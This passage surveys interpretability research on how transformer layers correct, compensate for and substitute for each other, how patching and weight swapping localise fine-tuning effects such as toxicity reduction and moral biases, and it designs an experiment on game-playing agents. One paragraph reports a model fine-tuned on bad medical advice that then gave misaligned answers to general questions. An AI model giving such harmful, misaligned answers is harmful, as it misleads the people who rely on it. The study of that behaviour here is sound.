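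Changing a behaviour at a layer does not show that it is located there, largely because the residual stream carries the change forward to later layers. If the layers that turn a preference for risk into an answer come after layer 28, a vector added at layer 18, 22 or 28 can reach all of them. Training a vector at any of these three layers can then have much the same effect.

But later layers can cancel part of what a layer adds. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Gemma and Llama 3, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous one had added, mostly in the first two thirds of the network. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring additions was about −0.2. If the two additions have the same length,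 the later one cancels about a fifth of the earlier one.

The later layer responds to the earlier one. Scaling up a layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly, and scaling it down weakened the opposition.

The correction is also selective. If a small push along some direction makes the next layer add λ times that push, the total is 1 + λ times the original push. In Llama 3.1 8B, where one layer was correcting another, the main directions of the earlier layer's output fell into two groups. The next layer cancelled nearly all of the push in one group (λ close to −1) and increased it by half in the other (λ about 0.5).

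Failed edits are therefore weak evidence too. If steering at layer 9 has no effect, the behaviour may not depend on that layer, or layer 10 may have cancelled the steering vector. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this cancellation is one reason steering sometimes requires setting a feature to as much as ten times its highest natural value. They did not test this directly, but they found that the correction starts to weaken once a layer's contribution is more than doubled.

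### Skipping, swapping and repeating layers

Neighbouring layers also overlap in what they do. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers or swapped two adjacent ones, with no retraining. The altered models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, and swapping did less harm than deleting.

The first layer was the main exception, since deleting or swapping it ruined the predictions. Swapping the last two layers also ruined them in the Pythia models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had earlier deleted one layer at a time and found that only the first was crucial. Deleting the first layer would therefore remove an agent's forgiveness along with nearly all its other abilities.

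Those results are averages over ordinary text, much of which is easy to predict. An agent that gives two moves almost equal logits could switch between them after a layer deletion that hardly affects the average. The averages do show that most layers have no exclusive job that the whole network relies on.

Networks tolerate larger changes much less well. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) reports that swapping single layers did little harm outside the input layers, but that accuracy in an ordinarily trained model fell quickly as the swapped blocks grew. Models whose developers had added layers gradually during training had only modest losses for blocks of up to four layers. The effect of skipping layers also depends on whether they are next to each other. In *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026), the model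 LLaDA-8B kept 94% of its score on school maths problems when it skipped eight well-chosen, spread-out layers, but only 40% when the selection could include consecutive layers. A layer's neighbours can apparently compensate for its absence, but not if they are skipped too.

Redundancy between early layers differs from redundancy between late ones. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped single layers of Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths problems and measured how much each later layer's contribution changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later computations considerably. Skipping one in the second half changed them little, but affected the model's next token about as much as skipping an earlier one did. Skipping late layers only at earlier tokens had almost no effect on later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top.

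This gives another reason to expect "late decision layers" in any agent, since late layers refine whatever the model is about to say.

Whether two layers count as redundant depends on the test. Garcia (2026) compared two such tests in *No Free Swap*. Replacement copies one layer's weights over another's, so one computation is lost. Interchange swaps the two layers, so both still run but in a different order. In Qwen3-8B, the tests led to different choices of layers to remove, and removing those chosen by interchange did several times less damage. In Llama 3.1 8B, the tests worked equally well. Activation similarity was also a poor guide in Qwen3-8B. Removing the single layer chosen by centred kernel alignment, which measures that similarity, raised perplexity by 9.6%, compared with 2.5% for the layer chosen by interchange.

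The most flexible experiments let the sequence of layers vary from one prompt to the next. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) skipped some blocks of layers and repeated others in six frozen models, searching for sequences that led to correct answers on maths problems. In five of the models, the search found a working sequence shorter than the normal one for most of the problems it could solve.

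In Qwen3-8B, accuracy collapsed when a block spanning the boundary at layer 6 was skipped or repeated, but skipping did little harm after about layer 25. Among sequences that corrected a wrong answer with at least two changes, undoing one change broke the correction 45% to 67% of the time, depending on the model.

The search had access to the right answers and tried many sequences for each problem, so some of its successes may be luck. Similarly, someone who tries hundreds of ways of skipping an agent's layers will probably find one that turns a defection into cooperation, but this would not show that the skipped layers were the source of the defection.

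### Compensation for a missing component

Ablation can also mislead because removing one part of a network changes the output of other parts. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model that was completing factual statements. When they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 raised the original answer's score more than before. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lowered the leading answer's score, also lowered it less. As a result, a layer's direct contribution to the answer was a poor predictor of the effect of ablating it.

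Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for individual heads, on ordinary text and in several model families:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct word, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so other parts of the network compensated for 60% of the loss. In practice, the amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes there was none, and sometimes the logit ended up higher than before the head was removed.

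Part of the repair comes from the final rescaling and involves no reaction from any head or neuron. Removing a head often makes the residual stream smaller, so the rescaling shrinks everything less. If the original size is S and the new one is S′, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If a logit is 10, the rescaling ratio is 1.02 and the removal takes away a direct effect of 0.5, the logit falls by only 0.31. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair. Rescaling matters less for the gap between two moves, because the gap is usually smaller than the logits. If the gap is 2, the same removal lowers it by 0.47, close to the full 0.5.

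Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does, and that "repair" is the wrong word for it. On their account, some components always counteract an earlier component, in proportion to its signal. When researchers remove the signal, the counteraction disappears too, so these components appear to compensate for the loss.

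In a made-up example, a head adds 3 to the gap in favour of cooperation, but removing it lowers the gap by only 2. A later neuron could account for the difference in two ways. It might normally subtract 1 in response to the head, so removing the head also removes that subtraction. Or it might be a true backup, which normally does nothing but adds 1 if the head is missing.

| Removed | Gap with a counterweight | Gap with a backup |
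|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 3 |
| The head | 0 | 1 |
| The neuron | 3 | 3 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Removing the head has the same effect whether the neuron is a counterweight or a backup, but removing only the neuron raises the gap in the first case and leaves it unchanged in the second.

Ahmad and colleagues used a finer test. They had four models judge statements as true or false, and in each they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then varied the strength of these neurons' signal, λ, from 1 (normal) through 0 (neutral) to −1 (the value for a matching statement with the opposite truth value). A backup should do nothing until the signal becomes weak enough. A counterweight should follow a straight line:

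contribution = own + γ × λ

Here "own" is the component's contribution when the signal is neutral, and the slope γ is negative for a counterweight. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the contributions at two others with a typical error of 9% of each component's range.

That is good evidence for counterweights in this task. But the researchers had selected the 81 components for their connection to words about truth and falsehood, so the result doesn't rule out real backups elsewhere. They also found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate. This suggests the mix of causes depends on the task.

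The same ablation result means different things under the two explanations. If a backup takes over when layer 20 is missing, layer 20 may still be what normally makes the agent forgive. If a counterweight was already cancelling part of layer 20's output, the smaller change in behaviour accurately measures the layer's normal net effect. Removing the counterweight would make the agent more forgiving, so a researcher might wrongly call it a "retaliation" component when it only moderates layer 20's output.

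### When localisation does help

Localisation can still help in choosing an intervention, especially a simple one. When Wang and Veitch used plain steering vectors, the heads they selected by probing worked far better than random ones. Trained edits removed most of that advantage, though the selected heads stayed slightly ahead on multiple-choice questions. Someone who wants to make a model more truthful without training the edit therefore has good reason to start with a probe.

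Localisation can also identify the right token or type of component even if it picks the wrong layer. Hase and colleagues credit causal tracing with drawing attention to feed-forward blocks at the last token of a fact's subject, and ROME works better on average at that token than at others. For an agent, patching might likewise show that an edit should apply at the word for the opponent's last move, without showing which of ten layers to edit.

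Tracing had a more direct success in the toxicity study. Besides teaching the model a new reply, Das and colleagues tried to delete the toxic one by lowering its probability. On about 100 prompts, deletion in the layers chosen by tracing left 22.3% of completions toxic, compared with 19.4% for random early layers, but perplexity was lower (102 compared with 126) and the text was slightly more coherent. Tracing therefore found layers where deletion did less damage, though not the layers where it removed the most toxicity. The test covered one old model and a small set of prompts, so it would be risky to assume the same for an agent's moves.

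Single-layer adapters at roughly layers 18 to 28 of Gemma worked about as well as the full set, which narrows the search from 48 layers to about 11. This supports a claim about a region of the network where training can easily introduce risk-taking, but not a claim about layer 22 in particular.

Better evidence allows more precise claims. Ahmad and colleagues picked candidate components from the weights alone, looking for those that promote or suppress words for "true" and "false", and then tested each one by swapping in its value from the matching opposite statement. In Llama 3 8B, doing this to a single neuron in layer 18 removed 53% of the model's total effect on the verdict. Many of the other plausible candidates had no effect or had the opposite effect, which makes the result for this neuron informative. The swapped values came from real prompts rather than from training, so the experiment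 measured what the neuron normally does.

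## Comparing two agents that were trained differently

The claim that late layers make one agent forgiving while early layers make another pursue collective welfare compares two networks. Ablating a late layer can show that the forgiving agent depends on it, but the other agent may depend on the same layer just as much. To trace the difference, researchers have to compare the two agents directly, which is easier if both started as copies of one model because their layers and vectors then still correspond.

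### Weights, activations and swaps

The simplest comparison subtracts one network's weights from the other's, but the size of a weight change does not reliably predict its effect. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to write less toxic text. Its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, although all its weights kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals. In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) examined 29 combinations of model pair and behaviour. They found that the distribution of weight changes across layers did not predict the layer at which patching reversed the behaviour.

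Researchers can also run both agents on the same prompt and subtract one agent's activations from the other's, though a difference at one layer may have started in an earlier one.

The easiest part of the difference to interpret may have little effect. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, a 2026 study of fine-tuning, copying a fine-tuned model's values in an interpretable plane into the original model raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying 16 directions in which the two models' activations differed recovered 91% to 94% of the fine-tuned model's performance.

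Cross-model patching copies an activation from one agent into the other while both process the same prompt. This measures the activation's effect on behaviour, but it can lead researchers to attribute the agents' different behaviour to a layer that training never changed. Suppose training altered only layer 5 of the forgiving agent, which sends a signal that an unaltered layer 20 turns into cooperation. Copying layer 20's output into the other agent makes that agent forgive too, even though layer 20 is the same in both.

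Swapping weights avoids this mistake. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, put the trained weights of one component into the original model and let everything recompute. If F is the score of interest, the component's effect is

share transferred = (F(original with trained component) − F(original)) / (F(trained) − F(original))

In the example, layer 5 scores 100% and layer 20 scores 0%. Sun and colleagues used the method to study how models follow instructions. It pointed to sources in shallow layers, while heads in the middle layers gathered and routed the signal. Their F was the similarity between an internal activation and an instruction-following direction, so it measured behaviour only indirectly.

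For agents trained with low-rank adapters, the same experiment moves one layer's adapter from one agent to the other. The adapter's two matrices, B and A, have to move together. Replacing them with BR and R⁻¹A, for any invertible matrix R, leaves their product and therefore the adapter's effect unchanged, so B from one agent may not fit A from another. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) describes swaps of this general kind between a safety-trained model and a multilingual one, layer by layer and separately for attention and feed-forward blocks.

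### A moral bias that a single patch removes

People tend to judge a harmful side effect as more intentional than a helpful one, even if the person responsible was equally indifferent to both. Psychologists call this the Knobe effect. Raimondi and colleagues looked for it in three pairs of pretrained and fine-tuned models. In one of their 80 scenarios, a man releases a gadget to meet a deadline, although he knows it will kill babies and doesn't care. The model rates from 0 to 10 how intentionally he caused the deaths.

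Half of the scenarios had a harmful side effect and half a helpful one. The researchers collected 283 ratings per scenario from each model, varying the sampling randomness, and defined the bias as the mean rating for harmful effects minus the mean for helpful ones. They then replaced the fine-tuned model's residual stream with the pretrained model's at each layer in turn. The last column below gives the lowest bias they reached.

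| Model | Bias, pretrained | Bias, fine-tuned | Bias, best single patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 1.60 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 | 1.67 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 3.83 | 0.03 |

For comparison, 22 people who rated 20 of the scenarios in an earlier study had a bias of 3.15. Fine-tuning also increased the bias in two smaller models and in Gemma-2-27B, where it rose from 0.39 to 6.07. This is good evidence that the bias comes from fine-tuning.

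The evidence about layers is much weaker. Raimondi and colleagues concluded that the bias is localised in mid-to-late layers, partly because that is where the fine-tuned models' activations differed most between harmful and helpful scenarios. But patching the residual stream after layer 15 also undoes everything that fine-tuning changed in the layers before it. Sharma and Trivedi point out that this is equivalent to combining the pretrained model's layers up to that point with the fine-tuned model's layers after it. In any whole-layer sweep, a late enough patch must therefore bring the bias down to roughly the pretrained level.

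How early the bias disappears is more informative. To test the patched models' general abilities, Raimondi and colleagues chose central layers where patching left little bias (layer 11 in Llama, 15 in Mistral and 19 in Gemma). Llama has 32 layers, so about two thirds of them kept their fine-tuned weights and still produced little bias when given input from the pretrained model. That fits poorly with the idea that mid-to-late layers contain the bias. Those layers may be needed for it, but they apparently also depend on the output of the fine-tuned early layers.

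The patch also changed much more than the bias. Raimondi and colleagues call it surgical because average accuracy on four benchmarks fell by only about one percentage point, but gains on some benchmarks offset losses on others. Mistral's score on the general-knowledge test MMLU was 59% before fine-tuning, 53% after it and 59% with the patch. Its scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, were 43%, 56% and 46% in the same order. In all three models, the patch reversed at least 78% of the change fine-tuning had made to the MMLU score, and removing most of what a model learned in fine-tuning will usually remove a bias it learned there too.

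*Alignment is Localized* (2025) makes a similar inference about preference training. It replaces a layer's hidden states in one model with those from the other and treats the resulting change in output as that layer's causal contribution.

### Patching in both directions

Sharma and Trivedi give two possible explanations for why patching pretrained activations into a fine-tuned model removes a behaviour. The relevant changes may all be in the replaced layers, or later layers may also contain relevant changes but be unable to produce the behaviour from a pretrained input. Distinguishing these explanations also requires patching from the fine-tuned model into the pretrained one. If the early layers contain everything necessary, their output should install the behaviour. Sharma and Trivedi found that some behaviours switched at similar layers in both directions, while others needed many more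 layers to install than to remove.

Two controls make it unlikely that patching reversed the trained behaviour simply by disrupting the network. Noise of the same size as the difference between the models left the behaviour in place, and activations from unrelated text produced gibberish. The reversal therefore required the pretrained model's representation of the same prompt.

They also studied a version of Qwen2.5-14B that had been trained to give bad medical advice and, as a result, also gave misaligned answers to general questions. Patching at layer 20 cut the misaligned answers from 35.6% to 5.0%, but the model's medical advice still scored only 58 out of 100 for quality, compared with 82 for the original model. Patching at a particular depth can therefore reduce one effect of training while another remains. This happened only in a narrow band of layers, and a study that scored only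 one of the effects would have missed the difference between them.

Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, tests directly whether a change in the late layers works without the early ones. The method splits a model at a fixed layer and runs all four combinations of early and late layers from the original model, O, and the trained model, T. With Y(early, late) for the gap between the logits of the trained model's preferred token and the original's,

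interaction = [Y(T, T) − Y(T, O)] − [Y(O, T) − Y(O, O)]

The first bracket is the effect of the trained late layers when they follow the trained early layers, and the second is their effect when they follow the original early layers. If the two are equal, the effect of the trained late layers doesn't depend on which of these early layers they follow.

In OpenMath2, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on mathematics, the late layers had nearly the same effect with either set of early layers. They raised the gap by 3.43 logits after the original model's early layers and by 3.28 after OpenMath2's own. In five instruction-tuned models, the late layers raised the gap by an average of only 0.76 logits after the original early layers, compared with 2.44 after their own. Attributing the change to the late layers would therefore be reasonable for OpenMath2 but misleading for the instruction-tuned models,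 where the late layers' effect depended heavily on the early layers.

The same behaviour can be split between layers in different ways. Zhou trained pairs of models to give identical answers in formats such as JSON. One model in each pair learned to respond to ordinary instructions and the other to made-up codes. Both produced the right format at least 99.8% of the time, but the interaction was larger with the codes, by 5.6 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.2 in Llama. This difference varied greatly between training runs that differed only in their random seed. In Qwen3-4B, it was 3.1, 9.5 and 4.1 logits for the three seeds. Someone comparing a single pair of agents could easily mistake such variation for an effect of the reward.

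### Moral framing before and after instruction tuning

Training can also change how a network uses information it already had. Konrad and colleagues compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-4B on 100 moral dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*. They described each event once in sympathetic terms and once in condemning terms, asked whether the action was justified, and measured the gap between the logits for "Yes" and "No".

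| | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe for framing, best layer | 92% | 97% |
| Change in the Yes–No gap, sympathetic minus condemning | +0.04 | +12.18 |
| Alignment of framing with the answer, layer 25 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

The last row is the cosine similarity between two directions. One is the average activation for sympathetic descriptions minus the average for condemning ones, and the other is the output matrix's entry for "Yes" minus its entry for "No". In the pretrained model, the similarity did not exceed about 0.05 at any of the 34 layers.

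Interventions on the tuned model support the idea that it uses the framing. Averaging out ten heads in layers 23 to 25 removed 59% of the shift in the answers, but doing the same to ten random heads had almost no effect. At layer 20, copying the final position's activation from a condemning description into a sympathetic one recovered 89% of the difference in the verdict, and copying in the other direction recovered 52%. Konrad and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the model's tendency to condemn by default.

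These results are good evidence that instruction tuning changed how the model used moral framing. The pretrained model's lack of response is harder to interpret, because pretrained models often don't answer the questions they are given. It may fail to turn many kinds of information into a "Yes" or "No", in which case the finding is less about morality than about answering questions. Testing the model on simple factual questions in the same format would help settle this.

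Framing lines up best with the answer at layer 25, but the study has no evidence that training changed that layer in particular. Konrad and colleagues did not compare directions across the two models because separate checkpoints can have arbitrarily rotated coordinates. Zhou's results suggest that this is less of a problem for a model and its descendant. Correcting for the best-fitting rotation changed the average interaction in five model pairs only from 1.609 to 1.615 logits. Patching between the two Gemma models therefore looks feasible.

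A single framing direction also seems too simple an explanation. In *Shingeki no Features*, a related project with 40 dilemmas, steering Gemma 3 4B along the average framing direction recovered less than 5% of the difference in judgment. Konrad and colleagues had to remove four directions at layer 25 to eliminate 99% of the shift.

*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* found something similar at a larger scale. The activations that models use for moral endorsement could be recovered before any fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers reshaped them, but later preference training did not. Two game-playing agents could likewise both represent a defection and differ only in how they use that representation.

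### Traces of training in unrelated text

A difference between two agents' activations may have little to do with the behaviour under study. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models, each trained for one narrow purpose, such as believing false facts about baking cakes. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 ordinary texts unrelated to the training topic, took the first five tokens of each text, and averaged the difference in activations at the middle layer.

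The averages still revealed the topic of the training. Adding them to the model's activations made it write text similar to its training data. An AI agent that received information from the averages and could send the models five prompts identified the general purpose of the training in 91% of cases. An agent without this information did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues suspect that overfitting causes these traces. If every training example is about cakes, a model can reduce its errors by representing "cakes" all the time. To test this, they reset the fine-tuned model's activations to the original model's values along the direction of the average difference between the two. This worsened predictions on the training data in all three models tested. In two of them, it also improved predictions on ordinary text, as overfitting would imply. Mixing unrelated text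 into the training data weakened the traces considerably, although some models then learned the false facts less well. Broad chat training left few or no traces.

An agent that has trained only on the Prisoner's Dilemma is a narrow model of this kind. Comparing two such agents with each other should remove traces they share, such as a general association with games. It won't remove a constant preference for one of the moves. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that such constants can account for much of an adapter's effect. In 18 models with adapters trained to produce particular traits, replacing each adapter's output with a fixed average preserved 88% of the gain. Subtracting that average and keeping only the part that varied with the input preserved 33%. (The two figures add up to more than 100% because the parts overlap in their effects.)

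Measuring the activation difference on text unrelated to games is an easy way to detect a constant push towards cooperation, which could otherwise be mistaken for forgiveness.

### How an explanation of reduced toxicity changed

Work on toxicity shows how an account of training can be partly right and still leave most of the effect unexplained. Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, by direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO uses pairs of texts and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. They had already found feed-forward neurons that promote toxic words.

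After training, these neurons had almost exactly the same weights, but they were less active because small changes across earlier layers had shifted the residual stream. When the researchers multiplied the input weights of seven such neurons by ten, the toxicity score rose from 0.208 to 0.458, about its original level. Training had apparently left the toxic neurons in place and taught the model to avoid activating them as strongly.

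That last experiment shows that the neurons can produce toxic text if amplified enough, but not how much of the improvement came from quietening them. Yang, Sondej and colleagues, who included the original study's first author, Andrew Lee, measured this in four models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). In each original model, they set the 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity to their average activations after training and left everything else unchanged. The table shows how much of DPO's reduction in toxicity this reproduced, and the result for a much larger set of neurons.

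| Model | 256 toxic neurons | All neurons whose change lowered toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 24% | 121% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 17% | 117% |

The larger set contains about half of all feed-forward neurons. Yang and colleagues divide it into four groups by whether a neuron's output promotes or opposes toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before training. The other half of the neurons changed in ways that slightly increased toxicity, and leaving them out probably explains why two of the figures exceed 100%.

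This is strong evidence that DPO's effect is spread across the network. The evidence for four distinct mechanisms is weaker, because the researchers selected these neurons for having changed in the right direction, so a large combined effect was likely. The reanalysis agrees with the original account that the weight changes are distributed, as Lee and colleagues had already described. It revises the estimate of how much of the effect passes through a few recognisable neurons.

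Yang and colleagues found the largest reductions in the later layers, which they say may be partly because they derived their toxicity measure from the last layer. Scoring an agent's layers by how well their output matches the final choice between two moves could favour late "decision" layers for the same reason.

### An experiment for forgiveness and welfare

No published study appears to have swapped layers between game-playing agents trained on different rewards to find which layers make them behave differently. The experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could train some copies of Gemma2-2b-it on a deontological reward and others on a utilitarian one, with an adapter of the same rank in each of the model's 26 layers.

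Researchers would first have to confirm that the two agents differ in the way the comparison requires. The published agents of Tennant and colleagues don't, because in later tests the deontological agent mostly defected after a defection and the utilitarian agent kept cooperating when this lowered the joint payoff. Varying the payoffs during training and including more opponents that defect first would probably help produce the required difference.

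Two scores can separate the behaviours. Every test prompt says that the opponent has just defected, will defect again and that this is the last round. In half of the prompts cooperating raises the joint payoff, and in the other half it lowers it, while the agent's own payoffs stay the same. With d again for the logit gap between the two moves,

forgiveness = (d(raises) + d(lowers)) / 2

welfare = d(raises) − d(lowers)

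If an agent's gap is 2 in both cases, it scores 2 for forgiveness and 0 for welfare. If its gap is 2 when cooperation raises the joint payoff and −2 when cooperation lowers it, the agent scores 0 for forgiveness and 4 for welfare. Repeating the test after the opponent has cooperated shows whether a high forgiveness score only reflects a general tendency to cooperate.

If forgiveness comes from the deontological agent's late layers and concern for welfare comes from the utilitarian agent's early layers, combining the two agents' adapters should give the following scores.

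| Early adapters | Late adapters | Forgiveness | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Deontological | 2 | 0 |
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | 0 | 4 |
| Utilitarian | Deontological | 2 | 4 |
| Deontological | Utilitarian | 0 | 0 |

This test is demanding because no one trained either hybrid, yet one should be forgiving and respond to collective welfare, and the other should do neither. If the hybrids behave differently, Zhou's interaction formula measures how much each half depends on the other. The researchers should fix the boundary between early and late layers in advance and check that the hybrids still put nearly all their probability on the two permitted moves.

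Swapping single adapters would then show whether any one layer matters on its own. Swapping them cumulatively (layer 0, then layers 0 and 1, and so on) would detect layers that matter only in combination. Both kinds of swap should be done in both directions between the agents. Because these agents differ only in their adapters, a cumulative swap through layer 12 is identical to patching the residual stream after layer 12 at every position, so comparing the two results is a way to check the code.

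The comparison needs several agents per reward, and testing more prompts can't make up for having too few. Two agents trained with the same reward but different seeds will also differ, and swapping their adapters shows how large an effect to expect from chance. With three agents per reward, there are only 20 ways to assign the six agents to two labelled groups of three, so even the most extreme result would occur by chance 1 time in 20. With six agents per reward, there are 924 ways, and that chance falls to 1 in 924.

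Twelve agents form 66 pairs, 36 with different rewards and 30 with the same reward. Each pair needs 52 single swaps and 50 cumulative swaps, which makes 6,732 hybrids in total. Testing each hybrid on 400 prompts takes about 2.7 million short runs of a small model.

The results would count against the layer claim if swaps between agents with the same reward had effects of similar size, or if the same layers changed both scores. If the effects were spread thinly over all 26 layers, it would be wrong to describe them in terms of "early layers" and "late layers". A positive result would show only how this training procedure distributed the changes when it could alter every layer. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) trains separate adapters on only the early, middle or late layers, with the same rank per layer. Doing this with each reward would show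 whether the agents could have learned the same behaviour in other layers.

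## Controls for whether a component is specific to one behaviour

If ablating ten attention heads makes an agent less forgiving, those heads may be specific to forgiveness. Or they may contribute to every judgment of good and bad, or respond to a single word in the prompt. The agent's forgiving behaviour depends on the heads in all three cases, so ablation alone can't distinguish these explanations. Distinguishing them requires prompts that vary forgiveness, moral judgment and wording one at a time.

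Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, built control prompts for moral judgment. They tested seven open base models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and the instruction-tuned version of each. The models completed phrases such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". An attention head that changes the answer could be responding to the moral content, to the fact that the phrase invites a judgment by some norm, or to the word "morally".

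### Pairs, frames and raters

Each test item is a minimal pair, meaning two short phrases that differ in one to three tokens, with one phrase better than the other by some standard.

| Kind of pair | Standard | Shared text | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | Morality | … a crying child at the playground | Comforting | Mocking |
| Normative | Prudence | … the tent before the first camping trip | Inspecting | Forgetting |
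| Normative | Etiquette | … the host when you arrive at a party | Greeting | Avoiding |
| Normative | Aesthetics | … the hedges in front of a historic mansion | Trimming | Hacking |
| Normative | Evidence | … a surprising statistic before citing it | Verifying | Trusting |
| Descriptive | None | The harvest after a season of … | steady rain | severe drought |

The normative pairs are the most important control. They match the moral pairs in length and sentence templates and also require judging someone's conduct, but by a standard other than morality. A head that responds only to moral content should matter less for the normative pairs than for the moral pairs.

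Each phrase appears in three frames, the fixed text around it. In the first, two priming sentences call a sunny day good and a flat tyre bad, and the prompt ends in "is morally". The second has the same priming but ends in "is", so comparing the two isolates the effect of the word "morally". The third ends in "is morally" and has no priming. The priming makes the model more likely to continue with an evaluative word. The model's answer is the score

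S = P(14 positive words) − P(14 negative words)

where the lists contain words such as "acceptable" and "wrong". The score of the better version minus that of the worse one is the model's preference.

Five people who did not know the intended categories rated 242 pairs. A pair stayed in the study only if at least four raters picked the intended better version and at least four identified the intended kind of standard. On a scale from 0 to 3, the median moral rating also had to be at least 2 for moral pairs and at most 1 for the others. This left 80 moral, 107 normative and 40 descriptive pairs. The raters saw the intended contrast, giving the moral pairs an average moral rating of 2.8 and the normative pairs 0.2.

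Before running any model on these pairs, the researchers wrote down their hypotheses, the heads to test, the main analyses and how they would interpret each possible result. They ran the models on all candidate pairs and used only the ratings to decide which ones counted, so they could not drop pairs that gave inconvenient results. They labelled the many analyses they added later as exploratory.

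### From raw effects to shares

An earlier search had supplied the heads. It used 73 moral pairs ending in "is morally" and 32 descriptive control pairs with endings such as "is typically". For each pair i, activation patching copied the output of one head h from the run on the better version into the run on the worse one:

e(i, h) = S(worse version, with h's output from the better one) − S(worse version)

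In Llama-3.2-1B, the average size of this effect was significantly larger on moral pairs than on control pairs for 442 of the 512 heads (86%). The average over all heads was 2.25 times as large on the moral pairs, so the test mostly detected something about those prompts that increased the effect of nearly every head. It does not show that so many heads are specific to moral behaviour.

To remove this general difference, Liga and colleagues divided each head's effect by the total for the pair:

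share(i, h) = |e(i, h)| / Σ |e(i, h′)|

The sum runs over all the heads h′ in the model. A made-up model with four heads shows what the division does.

| | Head A | Head B | Head C | Head D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on a moral pair | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Effect on an etiquette pair | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Share on either pair | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 100% |

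Each of the four heads has twice as much effect on the moral pair as on the normative pair, but none accounts for a larger share of the total effect. The specificity of a group of heads is its average share on moral pairs divided by its average share on normative pairs, so a value of 1 means no preference.

Comparing each head's share of the effect would miss a moral mechanism that strengthened every head equally, but there is no sign of one in the raw effects. In a pilot on Llama-3.2-1B, the descriptive controls were replaced with 81 normative pairs that also ended in "is morally". The average raw effect on moral pairs was then 1.03 times that on the controls, down from 2.25. The original difference therefore came from the ending, the answer words or the descriptive content of the first controls, not from morality.

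In the pilot, 210 of the 512 heads had a significantly larger share of the effect on moral pairs than on controls, even though the controls used the same frame. Any two sets of prompts divide the effect among heads somewhat differently, so comparing shares will find "moral" heads whether or not any head responds to morality. Heads picked for their large effects on one set will also tend to have larger shares on that set.

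Chance makes this selection bias worse. Suppose none of 512 heads is specific to the behaviour, so each has a true ratio of 1, but random variation between prompts gives the measured ratios a standard deviation of 0.2. The ten highest ratios will average about 1.5. Measuring the same ten heads on new prompts should bring the average back to 1.

The researchers therefore took the ten heads per model with the largest differences in the first search and tested them on the new pairs. They also repeated the selection on the new pairs, choosing ten heads on half of the moral pairs and testing them on the other half. For comparison, they chose ten heads on half of the normative pairs. With priming and "morally", the heads chosen on moral pairs favoured moral pairs by a factor of 1.04, and those chosen on normative pairs favoured normative pairs by a factor of 1.01. Without "morally", the factors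 were 0.99 and 1.12. If the heads chosen on moral pairs had included specifically moral ones, that group should have shown the stronger preference in both frames.

### The candidate heads on new pairs

The ratios below are averages over the 14 models. The confidence intervals are 97.5% for the two primed frames and 95% for the third.

| Frame | Moral share ÷ normative share | Interval |
|---|---|---|
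| Priming, "is morally" | 1.00 | 0.92 to 1.07 |
| Priming, "is" | 0.90 | 0.84 to 0.96 |
| No priming, "is morally" | 1.12 | 1.05 to 1.18 |

According to the plan, an interval entirely between 0.8 and 1.25 would mean no meaningful specificity, and all three intervals fall within that range. The small preferences in the last two rows are statistically significant but point in opposite directions. The candidate heads also don't depend on the word "morally". Without it, they still carried four to five times the share of ten random heads.

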